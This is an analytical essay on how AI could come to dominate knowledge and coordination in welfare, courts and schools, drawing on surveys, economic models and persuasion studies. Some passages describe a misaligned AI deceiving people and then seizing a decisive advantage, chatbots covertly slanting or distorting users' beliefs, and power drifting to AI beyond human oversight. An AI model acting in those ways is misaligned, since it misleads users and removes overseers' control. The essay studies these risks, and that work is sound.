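# AI as a main channel for knowledge and coordination, and how it could come to dominate without anyone intending it

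## The claim and its six premises

Welfare offices, courts, police forces and schools have started to use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that officials and teachers used to do, such as reading files and drafting decisions. People who deal with those institutions also use AI to find out what the rules are and what to do about them. "Quasi-hegemonic AI" is one name for where this could end. A hegemon is a power that predominates mainly because others accept it and have grown used to it. "Quasi-hegemonic AI" has no standard definition, but here it means AI that has a hegemon's reach and acceptance in several core domains, with no office or mandate and not necessarily a single will.

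Suppose a woman loses her job and claims housing support. Software at the welfare office reads her bank statements and gives the caseworker a summary and a recommendation to refuse the claim. The caseworker, who has forty other files that day, follows it. The woman asks a chatbot whether the refusal was lawful and uses it to write an appeal. At the tribunal, another program condenses the file and drafts a ruling for the judge to sign. Meanwhile, she has applied for a job in a care home, so the police run a background check, using a program that sorts old records into relevant and irrelevant ones. Her son's school uses an AI tutor that picks his exercises and marks his essays. These five products have different branding, but they all run on two or three AI models whose makers trained them on much the same text in much the same way.

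Suppose those models share one mistake, say about whether a loan from a relative counts as income. The welfare office's summary contains the mistake, and the chatbot repeats it, so the appeal leaves out her best argument. The draft ruling then repeats the mistake, which looks to the judge like independent confirmation. Nobody lied, and no company set out to run a city's benefit system. The caseworker could still check the regulations, but she hasn't for a couple of years.

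The argument behind the picture has six premises:

1. People come to know what is true, or what the rules require, mainly through AI.
2. They come to act together mainly through it as well.
3. The systems in different domains are the same, or alike.
4. Dependence on these systems gives power to them or to whoever controls them.
5. Separate decisions can produce this situation although none of them aims at it.
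6. Once the situation exists, it is hard to undo.

In the first two premises, "mainly" means that most of the relevant knowledge or decisions in a domain pass through AI, and that people hardly use the other routes or have let them decay. A caseworker who consults a chatbot every hour but still knows the rulebook would not count. Knowledge here also includes more than facts. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026) describes educational AI systems that organize concepts, recommend an order of learning and implicitly set the standard for what counts as understanding. Peer review and professional debate used to settle such standards, and left them open to challenge. Prices, rules and commands have long coordinated the decisions of strangers. The second premise is that AI takes over much of that work, for instance by deciding which claims an office handles first and which cases a tribunal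 hears together.

The third premise matters because if every office used a different system with different faults, the tribunal would catch some of the welfare office's errors. This premise does not require a single supplier. Without the fourth premise, the rest might describe only heavy use of a good tool, much as people rely on dictionaries without being ruled by the publishers. The obvious way for reliance to become power is for someone else to control something people need and cannot easily get elsewhere.

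The fifth premise is only that AI can come to dominate without anyone intending it, so it could still be true if some AI company did want to dominate. It would be doubtful if people reliably noticed such a drift and stopped it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this objection to accounts of gradual disempowerment, the related hypothesis that people lose influence over their institutions step by step as AI replaces human participation. In Jedlička's view, those accounts describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how societies have usually behaved. Such resistance also matters for the sixth premise, since a dependence that a legislature could end within a year would be a much smaller problem.

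### Models, providers and deployers

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many different products and services run. The tutor in the school and the summarizing tool in the welfare office can run on the same model. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. For example, an agent could collect the woman's payslips, fill in the claim form, submit it and chase the reply. The provider is the company that trains a model and controls access to it. The deployer is the agency, court, army, school or firm that uses the model in its own work.

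Often a software firm between the provider and the deployer builds the actual product. One of the 272 AI specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) observed that such firms very often inherit the decisions and capabilities of the platform they build on. The specialist wrote that many developers simply switch on the platform's own bias detection and trust it. This is one way in which products sold under different brands can end up with the same faults.

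The woman herself is a user of the chatbot. She is not a user of the welfare software, which she never sees. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the same survey, has a separate category for people in her position, "affected stakeholders", meaning those whom AI decisions or outputs affect indirectly. One panellist explained the need for it with a bank: the bank is highly vulnerable to bias in its AI, but the person who does not get the loan is extremely vulnerable, and that person is not the AI's user. (The survey's labels differ a little from the ones above. It calls the provider a "general-purpose AI developer" and keeps "infrastructure provider" for companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data.)

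### Who would hold the power

The fourth premise does not specify who gains from the dependence. It could be the model, the provider, the deployer, the state or nobody, and the answer affects what anyone could do about the dependence.

A model can hold power without wanting anything if its outputs steer thousands of decisions in a pattern that no person chose or can check. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes this possibility seriously for the economy. The paper notes that most of the debate concerns AI that concentrates power in a small group of people, but that a great deal of power might pass to AI systems themselves, because AI labour would be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee.

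*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points to the provider instead. It discusses the norms that developers build into a model, such as what the model will refuse to do. If those norms coerce users who do not endorse them, the coercer is the person or organisation that defined them, and the model is only the means. This indirect coercion can be real, depending on background conditions as well as on the model. The argument is persuasive for restrictions that somebody wrote, but it fits the mistake about the relative's loan less well, since nobody wrote that mistake into the models and the providers may not know it is there.

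Deployers have a more everyday kind of power. The welfare office has power over the claimant because it picks the product and decides whether caseworkers must read the file before they follow the recommendation. A specialist consulted by Saeri and colleagues said that firms that buy or license a model can and will ignore even effective safeguards against overreliance. But an office of this size has very little power over the provider, because it cannot retrain a foundation model and has little choice if the available products are alike.

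The state is a separate candidate even where the deployer is a public body, because a legislature can change the rules that an office applies and can also bind the provider. The survey offers a rough check on who could steer events. Saeri and colleagues asked how responsible each actor is for dealing with each risk, and defined responsibility as a mix of obligation, capability and causal influence, the last two of which are close to what people ordinarily mean by power. General-purpose developers received median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 out of 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored as high on most of them. Affected stakeholders scored 2 to 3 for responsibility on most risks, but 4 to 5 for vulnerability on nearly all. One panellist called the scores for governments a category error, arguing that a judge is not responsible for crime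 in the way that a criminal or a maker of lock-picks is.

The remaining possibility is that nobody holds the power. Each party may control only a fragment and be able to blame the others honestly. Saeri and colleagues mention the danger of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share responsibility and none of them ends up holding it. This possibility is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise, which needs somebody or something to receive the power. A defender of the argument can either show that a pattern without an owner can still dominate people, or admit that in such cases the woman suffers from bad administration and is not under anyone's power.

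### Takeover, coup and monopoly

The six premises don't require a sudden rise in AI capability or a coordinated betrayal by AI systems. Every model in the woman's case could be working as its provider intended, with an ordinary rate of error. The best-known scenario of AI catastrophe, in which an AI system seizes control, does require one or the other. In the usual version, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, a misaligned system (one whose goals conflict with human ones) acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception.

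A human group might also use AI to seize control. That would involve a plan, which some people would know about and an investigator could in principle uncover. The fifth premise is that no plan is necessary. But a dependence on AI that nobody planned would also be useful to a group that later sought control. One panellist described roughly this sequence, in which the three largest AI companies accumulate a critical mass of data and sell it to the government, which uses it for surveillance.

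In the more familiar case of a commercial monopoly, one firm controls the supply in a market and can raise its prices or let quality slip. Competition law exists to deal with this. Quasi-hegemonic AI could arise without a monopoly, because five firms in fierce competition may sell models that make similar errors. A monopoly also would not produce it by itself. Patients may depend heavily on the only maker of a drug, but they do not ask that company about unrelated matters, such as whether a refusal of benefits was lawful.

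### How seriously specialists take such risks

The survey by Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds. Between rounds, they see how the others answered and why, and may revise their own ratings. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The 272 panellists came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. For most questions, panellists rated only risks on which they said they had expertise, which included concentration of power for 80 of them and loss of human agency for 127.

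For each risk, panellists each spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harms included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and the global collapse of democracy. Panellists did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would add no new AI-specific safeguards, and then assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

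The panel ranked concentration of power fourth in severity among the 24 risks, with a mean score of 3.47 out of 5. The top three each scored 3.49. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 18% without new safeguards (95% interval about 12% to 25%) and 11% with them. Only five risks, including this one, stayed above 10% with safeguards. One panellist called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the entities that develop AI are often the ones best placed to capture its benefits. When panellists picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included concentration of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

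In the survey, loss of human agency means that people delegate key decisions to AI or that AI decisions reduce human control, so that people may feel disempowered or lose mental abilities. It ranked below the five most severe risks, and the panel put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe at between 5% and 10% with safeguards in place. One panellist gave 10% without safeguards and 5% with them, reasoning that gradual disempowerment and value lock-in create systemic failures, which cheap measures seldom address.

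Neither rating is an estimate of the six-premise claim. The survey's definition of concentrated power also includes the unfair distribution of benefits and rising inequality, and some of the written reasons are about market concentration. For example, one panellist pointed out that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, most of them now AI companies, make up 38% of the index. The comments on agency cover just as wide a range, including people who use a chatbot as a therapist. But two of the comments describe scenarios close to the claim. In one, people hand more and more decisions to the same AI tools, owned by the top two companies, and lose the ability to think critically as the owners gain influence. In the other, millions of agents together behave in ways nobody intended, and society depends on the system too heavily to "just turn it off".

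The percentages need some discounting. The panellists study AI risk and have no record as forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than practised forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also worry more than their colleagues. The severity scale creates a bias in the other direction, which matters more for a claim about slow dependence. It is based on deaths and financial losses, so it is easier to apply to an attack than to a gradual social change. Overreliance on AI, the risk in the survey nearest to the caseworker's habit, ranked 20th of 24 for severity but eighth among the panel's top concerns. Part of that gap may come from who answered, since only those with relevant expertise rated severity while everyone could vote on concerns. The panel may also have had worries about overreliance that the severity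 scale didn't measure.

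## AI as a source of shared knowledge

An epistemic mechanism turns scattered information into beliefs that people act on. A jury is one example. Another is a weather service, which turns readings from thousands of instruments into a forecast that people use to decide whether to take an umbrella. The first premise is that AI is becoming the main epistemic mechanism, including for small questions such as whether a loan from a relative counts as income.

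### Libraries, search engines, experts and newspapers

The woman with the housing claim could take her question about the loan to a library, a search engine, a solicitor, a newspaper's advice column or a chatbot. All of them leave out most of the available information, but the omissions are easier to notice with some than with others.

| Source | What it selects | Who can check it | Whether users see rival answers |
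|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Which books to buy and where to shelve them | Any reader | Yes, often on the same shelf |
| Search engine | Which pages come first | Anyone who opens the pages, though outsiders cannot inspect the ranking | Yes, but few people scroll far |
| Expert | Which facts and rules bear on the case | Other experts, professional bodies, courts | Only with a second opinion |
| Newspaper | Which events to report and whom to quote | Rival papers and the people in the story | Sometimes in the article, otherwise in other papers |
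| AI chatbot | What goes into a single answer, out of its training text and any pages it retrieves | A user who opens the sources, if the answer has any | Only if the user asks for them or tries another source |

A solicitor is like a chatbot in that both give a person one answer fitted to their case. But a solicitor who gets the law wrong misleads one client at a time, and the client can complain or sue. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, point out that people who hand a decision to a professional can usually challenge the result and hold someone responsible. With a language model, they may get a single answer with reasoning they cannot inspect, and have no recourse if it is wrong.

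The contrast is weaker for chatbots that link to their sources, since the woman can open the page and read the regulation, though she may not find it easy to check the answer this way. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults, found that only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate, while 46% expected AI to make complicated information or problems easier to understand.

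### Deference and automation bias

Nobody can check everything, so people believe doctors and auditors without following their reasoning. Philosophers disagree about how an authority's word should affect the weight a person gives to their own reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this dispute to AI systems that are more reliable than their users in some domain.

On one view, called preemptionism, the authority's word replaces the user's own reasons. The argument for this view relies on track records. Suppose a program correctly classifies 95% of payments as income or not, a caseworker manages 70%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of payments, and the program will be right in 89% of those disagreements, so a caseworker who overrules it on a hunch will usually be wrong.

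Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which the user weighs the authority's word along with the rest of the evidence. One of Lange's worries about preemptionism is that a program with an impressive record starts to look infallible, so users assume it has already considered whatever they know. Another is that many AI systems give a verdict without usable reasons. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for such a verdict has no grounds left to re-examine later.

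In practice the two views often recommend the same thing. Lange would have users defer to the system unless the question lies outside the domain where it has proved itself, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider. To apply any of these exceptions, the user needs knowledge from outside the program. The caseworker can notice that it keeps misclassifying family loans only if she still knows the rule, and a second program with the same fault will make the same mistake.

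Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without examining it. A caseworker may do this because she has forty files to finish, without having concluded that the program is more reliable than she is. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that such pressure can turn human supervision into a rubber stamp, with the machine supplying the framing, the options and the default. Research on automation has also found the opposite habit, in which people under-use machines or abandon them after seeing a mistake.

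Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "delegation" only for cases in which someone acts on AI output in a consequential matter with little checking, comparison or thought, so asking a chatbot for background does not count. They conclude that existing studies do not establish that delegation in this sense is widespread, because most of them measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use.

### The knowledge-collapse model

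Even sensible deference to AI could do damage if the knowledge that lets people catch errors is a by-product of working things out for themselves. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this possibility mathematically.

In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, like the rules on what counts as income. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, like what the payments into a claimant's bank account were for. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless on its own, so a perfect summary of the bank statements does not help someone who knows nothing about the law.

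A caseworker who works through a file by hand learns about the claimant and, in passing, something about the law. Some of what she learns about the law reaches colleagues and successors and adds to a public stock of general knowledge. But her addition is tiny compared with the stock, so she gains almost nothing from it. She decides how much effort to make based only on how it helps with her own files.

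AI enters the model as a source of advice about the particular case. The better the advice, the less she gains by studying the file. Her effort, e, settles where the cost of a little more effort equals the benefit:

e^(α−1) = k · G(X) · g(Y)

X is the public stock of general knowledge, and G(X) is the chance that someone who relies on it gets the general part of a decision right. Y is the combined precision of what she knows about the case from her own work and from AI. The value of a little more precision is g(Y), which falls as Y rises. The exponent α describes how steeply the burden of effort rises, and k is a constant. More accurate AI raises Y, which lowers g(Y) and so lowers effort. A larger public stock raises effort, because studying a file is more useful to someone who understands the law.

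The public stock then changes from one generation to the next:

next X = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + λNe))

N people pool what they learn, and each adds an amount λe, proportional to their effort e. The world changes at a rate Σ², which makes some of the old knowledge obsolete. If effort drops, the stock of shared knowledge shrinks, which makes effort less worthwhile, so effort drops again.

Whether this spiral stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the return on it falls by 1%. In the model, it equals 1/(α−1). When X is near zero, the effort needed to keep the stock from shrinking is proportional to X², while the effort people make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is below 4, people make more than enough effort as X gets small, and the stock recovers to a positive level, although more accurate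 AI lowers that level. If the elasticity is above 4, they make too little effort, and a small stock shrinks to zero.

When effort is this elastic, the outcome also depends on the AI's accuracy. Below a critical accuracy, a society that starts with enough general knowledge settles at a high level, while one that starts below a tipping point loses all of it. Above the critical accuracy, every society loses all its general knowledge, and people have excellent advice about their own cases but cannot use it.

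An elasticity of 4 is a demanding condition. It means that people would cut their effort to a sixteenth if the return on it halved, and that doubling their effort would make the last hour only about 19% more burdensome. That is hard to believe of a caseworker with a fixed working day, but more plausible for someone who can skip a subject without penalty. The figure of 4 depends on public contributions rising in proportion to effort. If they instead rise with effort to the power β, as in an extension of the model, the threshold becomes 4/β. For example, if thorough work is disproportionately useful to others, so that β is 2, an elasticity above 2 is enough for collapse.

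In the model, people are best off when AI is less than perfectly accurate, because beyond some point the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could reach the best level of accuracy by adding noise to AI recommendations. According to Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary, regulation would have to begin with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, but in the paper itself a society with a large enough stock of general knowledge can skip that phase. Unlike greater AI accuracy, better pooling of human knowledge, for instance through public forums and open repositories, always makes people better off in the model.

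### Objections to the model

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) accept that the model identifies a real cost that individuals ignore, but reject the popular reading that it proves collapse. Their most important objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. It probably varies a great deal. Licensing, liability and reputation keep doctors and lawyers learning, while people may quickly drop effort that nobody monitors.

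Kallel and El Louadi propose to measure the elasticity of effort by comparing teams or firms that receive AI assistants at different times. But they define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, while the threshold of 4 concerns the response of effort to its return. They concede that their design would not recover the underlying parameter, so even a clear result would not show which side of the threshold an occupation is on.

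They also criticize the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, citing AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere. This objection applies only to the basic version of the model. In an extension by Acemoglu and colleagues, AI does produce general knowledge, and the stock of that knowledge never reaches zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. Whether AI adds more knowledge than it displaces remains open, and it could easily do so in structural biology but not in housing law.

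Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model has two fixed kinds of knowledge, so it cannot account for new skills, such as judging AI output. They argue that people raised similar alarms about writing, printing and the internet and were largely wrong, though they grant that AI differs in replacing the inference itself. Their last objection is that no company has a reason to make its own product less accurate. Robbins adds in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out the old people who pass on what they know.

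The best field evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report a study in which the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model's prediction that people stop contributing in public once they get good answers in private. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to internal wikis and private chats, in which case the knowledge still exists but outsiders can't see it.

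The assumption that people must supply the general knowledge themselves matters more for the first premise than the exact threshold does. A chatbot can both summarize the file and explain the housing rules. If it also kept up with changes in the rules, decisions could stay good while human understanding declined. That would avoid the model's collapse in welfare, but AI would still be the main channel.

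The difficult part is keeping shared knowledge current. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained a series of language models, each on a mix of fresh data and its predecessor's output, in an invented world of 2,000 facts that changed at a set rate. The faster the facts changed, the less accurate the models became and the more often they gave outdated answers. Le connects this with Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Copying takes less effort than finding out, so it spreads until so many copies are out of date that copiers do no better than people who find out for themselves. In Le's equations, someone must always keep doing the work of learning what is true now. Under some conditions, the paradox has a stable solution in which users check answers and find out for themselves when an answer fails.

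### Distortion and persuasion in actual use

Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million conversations with its Claude chatbot from one week in December 2025 to see how often they might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. After purely technical conversations were filtered out, a Claude model rated the rest, and researchers validated the ratings against human labels. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, for example where Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The rate was 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, such as sending a message drafted by Claude that did not reflect the user's own values. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The rate of potential distortion was about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle, but about 3% for legal and government matters, the category that includes the housing question.

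Users did not reliably notice distortion. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that wasn't really theirs, but it stayed high when users had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it. This makes sense, since people can tell when they regret a message but not when they hold a false belief.

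The moderate and severe cases became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic cannot tell whether behaviour changed or only the mix of people who leave ratings. The analysis covers a single company's consumer product, and it measures the potential for harm, which is easier to see in a transcript than harm itself. Its severe cases include fabrication, delusions that the AI confirmed and complete scripts for personal decisions, so it might miss a polite, plausible mistake about family loans.

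A provider could also slant answers on purpose. AI is persuasive when it openly argues a case. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a static AI-written message, and 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) puts AI's advantage in that comparison at about 5 points across nearly 20,000 conversations, but sees no evidence of such persuasion outside studies.

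*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) offers one explanation for the gap. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert slant moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

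This is good evidence that a provider could not easily shift settled political opinions by slanting everyday answers. It is weaker evidence about questions people have no opinion on yet. The woman, for example, has no prior view on the legal status of family loans, and she asks because she intends to act on the answer.

### Whether training ranks some knowledge below other knowledge

A channel can also favour some knowledge without containing any falsehood, by treating one way of understanding things as normal. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) argues that AI training does this in three stages. First, most models learn from internet text written disproportionately by English-speaking and Western authors, whose assumptions become the model's default. Second, training compresses this text into billions of numbers, so nobody can trace an output back to its sources or isolate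 one group's influence. Third, later training for safety and fairness adjusts the model's outputs but leaves the default in place. The paper calls the result epistemic subordination because the model contains the knowledge of minorities but treats it as a deviation.

They contrast this with a library, where any bias is in the content and a minority school can select against it by choosing its own books. In an AI-assisted curriculum, the bias is built into the tool. The community also can't build its own foundation model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs more text than exists in most minority languages.

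The evidence for an uneven default is good. Abiri and Towfigh cite a benchmark on which the best models did much better in English than in African languages. Their figures are inconsistent (about 70% in English against 40% in Swahili in the text, but 80.7% against 57.0% in Yoruba in a footnote), though both gaps are large. A low score in Swahili shows that a model performs poorly in the language, not that it treats Swahili speakers' ways of reasoning as inferior. Their medical example is more relevant. In one study, AI systems flagged LGBTQIA+ patients for mental health evaluation at six to seven times the clinical baseline, which looks like a built-in assumption about who is normal.

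The claim that training makes the default irreversible is harder to accept, because the essay ends with remedies that seem to contradict it. One connects a base model to smaller models that communities train on their own knowledge and norms. Another uses existing models to generate text from particular cultural perspectives, which would hardly work if those models could express only the majority's. A third would redesign alignment so that models represent the whole range of human values, although alignment supposedly leaves the default untouched.

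Even if a model can reason within a minority tradition on request, most users won't request it, so the default will shape most of what they read. Older mechanisms have defaults too. The Dewey Decimal system, which many libraries use to arrange their shelves, assigns most of its numbers for religion to Christianity. But a school librarian can rearrange the shelves in a week, while changing a model takes money and specialists.

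How much this matters depends on what else people consult. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, reaches a related conclusion with a formal model of AI systems that combine people's beliefs. In the model, replacing several specialized local systems with one global system worsens learning on at least one dimension. Keeping the local systems alongside the global one would avoid that loss.

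### A main channel or a popular one

More US adults are using AI in their personal lives. Between April and November 2025, the share who use it every day rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never use it fell from 51% to 38%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

Election surveys can compare AI with other sources of information, and in one from May 2026, AI was not the main way people expected to learn about candidates. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes this survey of 1,892 people, in which 68% named news articles as a likely source, 62% discussions with friends, family or colleagues, and only 15% an AI chatbot. An AP-NORC poll in late September 2026, which Pointer (2026) reported in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, found that about 21% of adults used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or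 ballot issue, 12% for information on how to vote, and 10% for information on voter registration.

Such surveys can undercount AI's role, because a friend may be repeating a chatbot's answer and a search page may open with an AI summary. They can also overcount it, because someone may use a chatbot every day but check everything important. Researchers could settle the question for housing benefits by sampling appeals and tracing where each claimant's belief about the rules came from, including what any adviser had consulted and whether anyone had opened the regulations. If most of the beliefs led back to AI and hardly anyone had checked them, that would be strong evidence for the first premise.

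Rule changes provide another test of whether sources other than AI still work. Many AI systems may keep giving the old answer for some weeks after a change. If advice centres, colleagues or forums spread the correction before the systems are updated, those sources still work, however many people use AI. They have weakened if the old answer also appears in claims and decisions and is corrected only once the systems are updated.

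An office could also switch its AI off for a month. If caseworkers reached the same decisions, only more slowly, the tool was popular but they didn't need it to decide cases. Researchers would have to check whether the decisions were correct as well as count them, because caseworkers who had forgotten the rules could go on issuing refusals at the usual rate.

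## AI as a means of coordination

A coordination mechanism makes the separate decisions of many people fit together. When timber gets more expensive, builders who have never met all use less of it, so the price coordinates them. A tribunal president who tells six judges which cases to hear on Monday coordinates them by command. Bureaucratic categories also coordinate people. Once the regulations define income, a thousand caseworkers can treat similar claims alike without talking to each other. Conventions work without payment or authority, as when people stand on one side of an escalator because they expect others to stand there.

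The second premise is that AI takes over much of this work. It needs its own evidence, because people can coordinate very well on a falsehood, and they can also know the facts without coordinating. If every AI model counts a relative's loan as income when the law does not, the welfare office, the advice centre and the tribunal will still agree, claimants can predict the outcome, and the files move quickly. The mistake may also last longer, because people often discover mistakes when two offices disagree. Conversely, two caseworkers who know the housing rules perfectly can both prepare the same file while nobody prepares the next one.

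### Hayek's knowledge problem

From the 1920s to the 1940s, economists argued about whether a central authority could coordinate a whole economy. Ludwig von Mises thought it could not, because without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices for them, and planners could not compare different ways of producing things. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set the prices itself and correct them by trial and error, as *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) recounts. The board would revise a price whenever it saw a shortage or a surplus.

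In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) turned the dispute into one about information. If a planner had all the relevant facts, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But the facts exist only in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, scattered among different people. Many of these pieces concern practical details rather than scientific knowledge, such as which machine is standing idle, who is good at what, or which ship is about to sail half empty.

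Hayek argued that such knowledge cannot reach a central board as statistics. Compiling a statistic means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. The knowledge also goes out of date, since people have to make new economic decisions only when something has changed. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a recent restatement of the argument, adds that much local knowledge is tacit: people can use it but find it hard to put into general rules. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the person on the spot.

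That person still needs to know something about everyone else, and learns it from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises and the users of tin economize, although hardly any of them know which happened. Makers of substitutes then adjust, and so do the users of those substitutes, without anyone giving orders or surveying the whole market.

*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes where the information for a collective decision is held from where the decision is computed. The information is almost always scattered, but the computation can range from fully centralized to fully distributed, with armies and bureaucracies somewhere in between. Hayek argued that because information is scattered, decisions must be too. AI could weaken that argument if it can collect what the people on the spot know.

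### The Brynjolfsson–Hitzig model

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) formally models Hayek's argument and examines what happens to it under "transformative" AI, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. Ownership matters because no contract can cover every contingency, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

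Each party first puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as a manager's work on learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they divide the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value. To apply it, imagine that the three parties arrive in random order and that each receives whatever its arrival adds. A manager arrives last in a third of the possible orders. In a sixth of them she arrives second, with only headquarters there before her. In the remaining half, headquarters has not arrived yet, so she is on her own, because the model does not let the two managers work together without it. Her reward for a little more effort is therefore:

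(1/3) · G + (1/6) · P + (1/2) · S

G is what the extra effort adds when all three work together, P is what it adds when she works only with headquarters, and S is what it adds when she works alone. G is the same whoever owns the cafés, so the comparison depends on P and S.

Her extra effort adds value v when she and headquarters run only her café. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which her effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together, and it is at least 1. The local autonomy share, α, is the fraction of v that she could achieve with her café but without headquarters, so it lies between 0 and 1.

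If she owns her café, P is v and S is αv. If headquarters owns both cafés, P rises to λv, but S falls to zero because she has nothing to run on her own. Apart from the shared term G/3, her reward is:

- with local ownership, v/6 + αv/2
- with central ownership, λv/6

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so joint direction has to make her effort at least 60% more valuable. If v is £60, for example, as an owner she gets £10 from working with headquarters and £6 from what she could do alone, or £16 in total. As an employee she gets £10 times λ, which exceeds £16 when λ exceeds 1.6. If α is 0.5, the threshold is 2.5. If a manager needs headquarters for everything, α is zero and any gain from coordination is enough.

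Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive to put in effort when it owns the cafés, so above the threshold, central ownership makes everyone put in more effort. This raises the total value, because each party receives only part of the return on its effort and so was doing too little to begin with. Below the threshold, central ownership can still be better if the extra effort at headquarters is worth more than the effort the managers withhold.

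### Moving knowledge to the centre

To represent Hayek's case, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that each manager's local knowledge cannot be passed on and that her café is useless without it. When headquarters works with only one manager, it can then run only her café, even if it owns both. The multiplier λ therefore drops out, and her reward under central ownership is v/6, or £10 in the example, against £16 if she owns the café. Headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns the cafés, because neither is worth anything to it without its manager. Local ownership therefore produces more, however large the gains from coordination would have been.

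According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, this assumption no longer holds once AI makes local knowledge transferable. AI can make old paper records searchable. It can also learn rules of thumb from recordings and transcripts of skilled people at work, including some that those people could not have explained, and find patterns, such as signs of fraud, that nobody on site knew about. Once headquarters can hold the knowledge along with the café, λ returns to the condition, which is again λ > 1 + 3α. Central ownership still isn't always better, since with α at 0.5 and λ at 1.5, managers would work harder as owners.

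Even if all the knowledge could travel, someone at headquarters would have to think about it. In a larger version of the model, there are N cafés and headquarters can process only K of them. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when:

λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, the threshold is about 12 if headquarters can process ten cafés, 2.4 if it can process fifty, and 1.2 if it can process all 100. The last figure is below the 1.6 for two cafés because dealings with headquarters carry more weight in a larger network. AI raises K by taking in more documents at once and finding relevant facts in very large stores of data. The formula assumes that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same factor however many cafés it links, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption.

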